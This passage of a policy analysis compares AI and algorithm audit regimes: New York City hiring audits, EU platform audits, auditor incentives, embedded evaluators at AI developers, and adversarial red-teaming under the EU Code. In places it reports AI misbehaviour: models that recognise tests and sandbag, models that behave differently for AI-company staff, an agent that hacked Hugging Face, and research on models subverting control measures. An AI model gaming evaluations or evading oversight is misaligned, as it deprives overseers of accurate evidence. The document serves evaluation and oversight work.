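The reply deals better with false statements than with comparing developers. The act specifies which topics a framework must cover but sets no common measures, so one developer may promise a blocking rate and another a number of hours of expert testing. Pellworth would have to publish a summary of its test results, which might include the 60% figure, but it chose the test and could choose an easier one.

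### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have it independently audited every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the software. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The city set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply.

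That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University looked for 391 employers' audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The researchers could not show that this was mass disobedience, though it looks like it. The law covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement, and the employer decides whether any of these is true. Two companies can use identical software and only one will need an audit. A missing report could mean that an employer had no such software, thought itself exempt, was still waiting for an auditor, had put the report somewhere obscure, or was hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said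 the law did not apply to them. The researchers could count the employers that had complied but not those that had broken the law, a situation they call "null compliance".

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors told a companion study's researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began, and the researchers could not find out why. Employers had a financial reason not to publish low ratios. The researchers put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

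Public audit reports remained scarce. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the ones they knew of and had 44 by early November 2024, 16 months after the law took effect.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that found the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department responsible had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had neither followed its own workbook for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's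 recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it now has a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division.

The law had some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in the city. But nobody can tell from the published audits whether hiring there has become fairer, which was the law's purpose.

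### Large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act sets its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) lists ChatGPT among the services that crossed this threshold in 2026. Every year, each company above the threshold must pay an independent auditor to judge its compliance with each of its obligations under the law. The auditor's opinion on an obligation can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" (Google, *DSA Audit Implementation Report*, 2025). The European Commission, which enforces the law against these companies, wrote in its rules for the audits that audit findings can "meaningfully inform regulatory supervision".

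Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Every company except Wikipedia received a negative overall verdict in that round, as Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* reports, but a single failed obligation was enough for that. The opinions on individual obligations were much kinder. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, give these shares:

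| Audit round | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| 2025 | 79% | 15% | 6% |

Gjorgjiev and his co-authors, who work for KPMG, see a measurable improvement in compliance. They may be right, but the shares in each row add up to 100%, so the figures apparently leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. Compliance therefore looks better when an auditor reaches no conclusion on an obligation that the platform failed to meet.

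Auditors often declined to give an opinion. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no opinion about Facebook, including the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. EY explained that the Commission was investigating Facebook and might have evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for declining on these grounds, and points out that an audit matters most where a regulator already suspects a violation. Albert thinks the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

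An auditor could give opinions despite an open investigation, as FTI Consulting did in the first audit of X, formerly Twitter. FTI was the only auditor in that round to issue negative opinions on the systemic risk duties. For example, X claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data but could not produce the assessment. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the same industry group as the three big auditors. BDO followed the group's guidance and withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating.

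Even where auditors gave opinions, they often let the company define what compliance meant. The law requires platforms to handle certain complaints in a "timely" manner, and EY measured Facebook against Facebook's own definition of that word, 72 hours. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no instance of EY telling Meta that its reading of the law was too lenient. FTI, by contrast, applied readability tests to X's terms of service and disclosed the benchmark it used.

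Auditors did little testing of their own either. Large platforms must offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after users chose it, but EY's audit did not mention the problem. For YouTube, EY checked that the documentation and code for recommendations matched what the company had published, but stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms.

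Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, trace such problems to ISAE 3000, the auditing standard behind the first round, which grew out of financial auditing. Under it, auditors inspect records, watch procedures, interview managers, seek confirmation from third parties and sometimes repeat a procedure themselves. These methods suit a system of accounts, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommendation algorithm behaves differently for each user. Its explanations can also be wrong. In a study the paper cites, TikTok told users that it was showing them a video because they had commented on similar ones. It gave this explanation for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond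 Self-Reporting*, also found that all 19 first-round reports had significant problems in how auditors had verified the platforms' transparency practices.

The audits did produce some useful evidence, including companies' internal benchmarks. Facebook, for example, considers a user to post illegal content "frequently" after seven violations in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours. Holznagel considers that surprisingly lenient, and a regulator can now challenge it. In the third round of audits, which companies are still publishing, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, but Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. Scott and Jahangir (2026) warn in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

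### How the Illinois act compares

Illinois has avoided New York City's worst mistake, which was to let companies decide whether the law applied to them, with almost no way for anyone to check. Its law is closer to the European model, in which the Commission designates the platforms that must be audited. When the Commission had designated 19, everyone knew to expect 19 audits. Illinois sets numerical thresholds, and from 2027 large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone will then be able to see whether a listed company has published an audit. A developer could still fail to disclose how much computing it had used for training, but only a few companies can afford to train such models, so officials should know whom to ask.

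Illinois also places the audit duty on the right party, the company that built the model. In New York the duty falls on employers, who mostly lease their software, and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the vendor's system or training data.

The weakest point of the Illinois act is its standard for judging a developer. The act requires a framework to describe how the developer reduces catastrophic risks, but does not require the risks to end up low, so auditors are left to rely on the developer's own definitions. Critics such as Holznagel saw it as a failure when European auditors did the same. However, the EU's rules also tell auditors to analyse whether a platform's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", so an auditor as bold as FTI could give a negative opinion on the substance.

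Outside standards could partly fill this gap. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their processes with the guidelines. Illinois requires each framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If a standards body agreed on how to measure a blocking rate, for example, auditors could hold developers to that measure without any change in the law, but only after the developers had written it into their frameworks.

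The reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" could lead auditors to return to the methods that Solarova and colleagues criticise, since no equivalent body of standards exists for frontier AI. The requirement of technical expertise should help. The duty to explain the audit's method should also help, since researchers, Albert notes, struggled to tell from the European reports what auditors had done and what evidence they had relied on. The act does not allow an auditor to skip a topic that the attorney general is investigating, but according to Holznagel the European law did not allow auditors to skip topics under investigation either, and Illinois would do well to issue guidance on this before 2028.

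Illinois officials will receive every audit, which improves on New York City, where no one collected the reports centrally. But a developer with a damning report will face a choice similar to the one the city's employers faced, between releasing it and risking its use in court, or withholding it and risking a penalty. The act creates no private right to sue, but it leaves other laws untouched, so people who blame a model for some harm could cite the report in a lawsuit. The penalty for withholding it is at most $1 million the first time, which is about 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. By contrast, the EU can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

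Finally, someone has to review the reports. In New York City, the department in charge read 32 companies' audits but missed nearly all the problems that the Comptroller's staff later found. The Illinois act requires officials to review developers' incident reports but not their audits.

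## Who performs audits, who chooses them and who pays

No official in Illinois has to review the audits, so much depends on who the auditors are. Each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The current candidates are non-profit evaluators, government institutes, and accounting, consulting and security firms. Some lawmakers would add independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would be legally recognised to verify developers' safety practices.

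### The candidates

| | Expertise | Independence | Legal powers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators | Strong on dangerous capabilities and misbehaving models | Often unpaid by the developer, but reliant on it for access | None | Small teams |
| Government institutes | Strong on testing, with access to classified knowledge of weapons | No fee from the developer, but exposed to politics | Varies by country | Larger teams, with many other duties |
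| Accounting, consulting and security firms | Strong on records, controls and computer security | The client chooses and pays, and may buy other services | None beyond the contract | Large, but with few frontier AI specialists |
| IVOs | Whatever the licence demands | Depends on who assigns and pays them | Whatever the law grants | They would have to build it |

Non-profit evaluators have the most practice examining frontier models for signs that they might escape human control. Money is not their main constraint. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay for more than a hundred audits at the lowest assurance level, based on rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues. But a small organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for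 public models in March and probed its systems for internal data in May. It believes that they got nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

Other specialist evaluators have commercial interests. Goodfire, a start-up that is one of OpenAI's new assessors, is partly owned by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025.

Government institutes take no fee from developers, and some governments can compel cooperation. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The UK AI Security Institute has instead worked by agreement with developers. Governments also have their own interests. The British government, for example, signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, hoping for investment and better public services.

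Accounting and consulting firms can assign hundreds of people to an audit, and they know how to trace a decision through a company's records. They also sell other services to the companies they audit. Anthropic has engaged Accenture as an evaluator, less than a year after the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's models. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it presumably wants to keep the partnership.

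### When the audited company picks and pays

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer with the 99% promise, receives bids from two honest auditors. One would write its own test requests in several languages. The other would rerun Larkfield's tests and check the paperwork for half the price. Larkfield has two reasons to hire the second auditor, because it is cheaper and less likely to find anything. If other developers reason the same way, then even without any dishonesty the thorough auditor will lose business until it becomes less thorough or closes.

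Many audit findings are judgement calls, such as whether a deviation is "material", and an auditor who hopes to be rehired also has a reason to settle them in the client's favour. In Europe, X replaced FTI with a more cautious auditor after FTI issued negative opinions. X may have had other reasons, but any auditor watching could conclude that a negative opinion might lose them a client.

Evaluators who take no payment from a company still have a reason to avoid criticising it, because they depend on it for future access much as paid auditors depend on it for future contracts. METR took no payment for its latest work at Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

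### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether this conflict of interest can be fixed comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit, in which a private firm measures their emissions and reports them to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

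They took 473 plants and drew lots. About half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- Teams from engineering colleges returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
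- In the second year, auditors whose readings had matched the back-checks earned more.

The researchers also sent teams to measure pollution at plants in the old system and compared the results with the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the real share was 59%. Suspiciously many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had picked a number that would pass.

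Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that incentives mattered more than skill or character.

The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Once the readings were accurate, plants that polluted too much risked fines or closure by the regulator. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state.

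Because the researchers introduced the four changes together, their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central fund, for example, might not get the same results.

### What could carry over to AI developers

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge each large developer a levy and pay the auditors from it at a fixed rate. The developers would still bear the cost, but no auditor's income would depend on pleasing a particular developer.

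Random assignment is harder in frontier AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and plenty of firms able to measure smoke. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers and about as many qualified evaluators. If a regulator excluded evaluators with recent contracts, shared investors or pending job offers, only one might remain. The lottery was meant to stop companies from choosing their auditors, and a regulator could also do this by appointing auditors itself for fixed terms and rotating them.

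Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator could pay a second team to repeat part of every audit, instead of back-checking only a sample of audits. The second team would need the same model with the same safeguards. Developers can change both within a day, so the developer would have to preserve the version that the first team examined.

Paying auditors for accuracy requires a way to check their findings. The Gujarat researchers could measure a plant's emissions again, but no similar measurement can show whether a frontier model has a hidden objective. The nearest substitute may be auditing games, in which auditors search a model for a deliberately planted flaw. A regulator could include such a model among the real ones and stop hiring auditors who repeatedly missed the flaw. Current games are too small and artificial to support a pay scale, but they could already identify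 auditors who make little effort.

The factories also had to keep their emissions below a legal limit. Under the Illinois act, developers mostly set their own limits, and honest auditing does not make lax limits stricter. The Gujarat result is therefore good reason to expect that a reform of this kind would make audit reports more truthful, but weaker reason to expect that it would make models safer.

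### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

IVOs would fit into a scheme that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for a given type of accident. It then licenses private bodies to work out how companies can achieve those outcomes and to check that they do. Every company has to hire a licensed body, and the government supervises these bodies and can withdraw their licences. The attraction is that private bodies can pay high salaries and update their methods faster than an agency can, while the state needs only enough staff to supervise them.

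The bipartisan FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House in July 2026, would bring IVOs into federal law and require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit requirement at a meeting with lawmakers. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had supported state AI laws but never a federal mandate for outside assessment.

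Congress has not passed the bill. Its current term ends on January 3, 2027, after which supporters would have to reintroduce the bill in a Congress under Democratic control.

Licensing improves on the present market because an auditor risks losing its licence as well as its client. But if developers can choose among licensed auditors, those auditors still have a reason to compete on leniency. American credit rating agencies operated under a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. The government recognised certain agencies, investors relied on their ratings, and the banks that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

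Who assigns and pays an IVO, and whether anyone repeats its work, therefore matter more than whether it holds a licence. The government also needs its own staff who can recognise a bad audit, so that it knows when to withdraw a licence. New York City's department lacked such staff when it reviewed the hiring audits.

### The White House accord

Companies may hire auditors well before any law makes them. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House, which included a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators but set no dates. In early December they agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

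| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

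As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline to finish. The commitment to hire an auditor also doesn't specify who qualifies, what the auditor will examine, whether the auditor will have access to the models, or who will read the report. A company could satisfy it with a two-week review of its paperwork or with a year of deep access. Hiring the auditor a month before the minimum standards are due is also odd, since the auditor will at first have no common standards to check against.

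Even so, the accord commits some companies to finding an auditor this month, though they have no audit duty until 2028. Later laws may copy the arrangements these companies make now. Two of the six have already done more than the accord requires.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to get a model shortly before its release, though OpenAI has let some of them test early versions since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public facts it could publish.

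Embedded evaluators can follow a model throughout its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have prevented some recent incidents. In one, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models; the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer's own staff may use a dangerous model for months before the public can, and much of the risk depends on whether the company monitors it properly, which an outsider cannot discover by querying the model.

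On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that urged the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators to verify that it had. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access at his company. The resulting arrangements differ considerably.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. It requires its evaluators to be expert and independent. They should not, for example, own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture and the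 biosecurity organisation SecureBio, but evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four assessors (Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire), each with a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest task with published details. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the methods people use to align and control them or their successors. They will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception,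 manipulation and reward hacking.

| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Limited to an agreed scope, in a secure on-site environment |
| Duration | No end date announced | Pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic cannot veto them | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
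| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| What evaluators may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depended on it | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, although he praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. He also finds it plausible that the pilot fulfills the White House accord, as OpenAI claims. If it does, the accord requires less than Altman had promised.

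One advantage of the narrower scope is that six people with four months to study a precise question may learn more about it than a team with broad access and no plan. But OpenAI approves each scope, so it has a say in which questions outsiders ask. A company could use that power to keep them away from a problem without redacting anything they write.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most substantial product of this kind of access so far. It examines whether AI is speeding up the development of better AI, which worries many researchers because it could leave less time to notice and fix dangers. The work began on August 12, before the October announcement, and lasted eleven weeks. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's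 staff, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis, but no money.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the assumptions behind the analysis, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

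METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but far less sure how much each of the other causes contributed. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR gave these polls very little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the results, and many experiments lead nowhere.

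Outsiders cannot check the central estimate. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how much algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could list what it had seen but not reproduce it, and regretted that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the material was commercially sensitive.

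Anthropic also narrowed the investigation halfway through. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Knowing that split would be very useful for verifying a promise to slow down, which was Amodei's stated reason for embedding evaluators. Anthropic could also decline METR's requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

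### METR's criticism of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published a review of a report Anthropic had made public three months earlier, in August. The public report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

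The public sentence was technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2. A compliance auditor might pass such a statement, but an expert with the underlying numbers would object to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

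METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. It found that the evidence did not adequately support the claim, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, had since appeared. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

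Anthropic has loosened its control over such reviews. As recently as October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review entirely, because they had started work before the new terms. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, despite the stricter terms, while the deeper investigation lost most of its best evidence. This is likely because the October reviewers had seen only the company's risk report, whereas the deeper investigation gave METR more access and therefore more findings that Anthropic might want to withhold.

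### Capture, redaction and scarce people

Soon after Amodei's proposal, Maurice Chiodo and Lilian Edwards told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, why they expected it to fail. Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, says he has audited around 30 AI companies, and Edwards is an emerita professor of technology law at Newcastle.

Chiodo predicted that evaluators with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks would come to see the staff as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic's own comparison with bank examiners gives them some support. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had not seen the financial crisis coming. He reported that examiners deferred too much to the banks, and one person told his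 team that capture had set in within three weeks. METR's staff are guests, without the legal powers those examiners had as public employees.

The companies and evaluators rely on rules about personal ties. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR disclosed that a member of its Anthropic team had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR has also criticised its host publicly in its reviews. However, it has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk each time, and nobody yet knows whether it would publish a finding that could stop a release. Shorter postings and regular rotation would help, but evaluators who leave after six weeks take their knowledge of the company with them. Chiodo says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million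 documents are as useless to them as none, so he presumably does not want auditors to keep their distance entirely.

Chiodo goes too far in saying that a company has "already lost the game" if its first proposal reserves the right to redact material. No sensible auditor would publish instructions for making a pathogen, and Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards replied that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and the November assessment largely supports her. Anthropic redacted the evidence to avoid helping competitors, and it alone decided what to redact on those grounds.

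Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, she says, so other scientists should be able to reach their own conclusions. Companies could also learn from one another's safety work. When most of the evidence is secret, outsiders can hardly tell a careful report from a credulous one. Publishing it would let them judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

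Giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy would remove part of this difficulty. Anthropic says it made the redactions because rivals could use the information, which is no reason to withhold it from officials who can protect it. Under the present voluntary terms, though, only those the company invites may see everything.

Chiodo's remaining objection is that there are too few qualified people. He argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands. METR examined a company of thousands with the equivalent of two and a half people, and it is now working inside OpenAI as well. Anthropic is talking to more organisations, and AI tools can do some of the reading. But AI companies most want to hire the same people who can do this work, as METR's disclosure of a job offer shows. Four more signatories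 of the accord are also due to hire auditors by the end of December.

Evaluators who work inside a company may also see slightly different behavior from a model than its customers do. Researchers at Transluce gave frontier models identical tasks and varied only who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at more length when the user appeared to work for an AI company.

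## How adversarial testing is required and carried out

Adversarial testers try to make the model fail, whereas embedded evaluators work largely with records, internal data and interviews. Some adversarial testers work from home with an ordinary account. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to do adversarial testing, while California's SB 53 lets them do it without outside testers.

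### One test from start to finish

Larkfield, the invented developer, has a new model almost ready for release, and four testers from an outside institute are going to attack it.

Testers first choose a harm narrow enough to test. "Biological risk" is too broad, so they ask whether the model can help a biology graduate make a pathogen more dangerous. Specialists write ten tasks that cover the hardest parts of that work, with a marking scheme for each. Where a real task would be too dangerous or involve classified knowledge, they substitute a harmless one that needs similar skills.

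The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page). Larkfield gives testers 20 business days and access to both the product it plans to sell and a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse anything.

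The testers use the helpful-only version to find out what the model can do at its best, which is called elicitation. A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, but also because it had poor instructions, no tools or too little computing time, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The testers therefore give it software tools, long running times and several attempts. The Code requires them to be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' practices, includes weapons tests that report results over five attempts, which is reasonable because someone misusing the model could also try repeatedly. Larkfield's model completes eight of the ten tasks, so the safeguards have a lot to block.

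The testers then attack the product. Plain requests fail, but after 30 hours of more skilled attempts they have usable answers to three tasks. A specialist grades each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer, using the marking scheme from the first day and without knowing which version produced it. An automated grader would be faster, but it might count a confident, useless recipe as a success.

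The testers report the three failures to Larkfield the same day through a secure channel. Larkfield relies on these reports because the Code forbids developers from storing or analysing outside testers' inputs and outputs without permission.

Larkfield adjusts its classifier, and the testers repeat their successful attacks, which now fail. This shows only that Larkfield has blocked those particular attacks, so the testers spend two more days inventing others and get a usable answer to one task. They also send ordinary biology questions to check that the product still answers them. If it doesn't, customers will complain and engineers may loosen the classifier again, as happened at Larkfield before.

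The published report describes the harm tested for, the model versions, the testers' access and hours, and the results before and after the fix, but leaves out the wording of the attacks. For tests before release, the contract usually determines when the testers can publish. For tests of a model already on the market, a developer's disclosure procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days under the Code, except where, for example, publishing would materially increase the risk.

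### What European law requires

Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. These providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). This wording does not specify who must do the testing, but Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate (European Commission, *Recital 114*).

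The Code is stricter. With two exceptions, a developer that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. The risks always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

A developer can skip outside testing if its model is about as safe as an existing reference model, or safer. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must have no reason to expect a materially greater risk. A model that clearly advances the frontier therefore can't qualify. However, a model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if no outsider tested it.

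The other exception applies when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This could become a large loophole because there are so few qualified evaluators. The Code's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. Many developers would then search in good faith and still fail to appoint an evaluator. A developer that uses either exception must justify it in its report to the EU's AI Office, so officials can at least see how often the exceptions are used.

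The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta could therefore argue that testing by its own staff is enough, and the Commission would have to decide whether it is.

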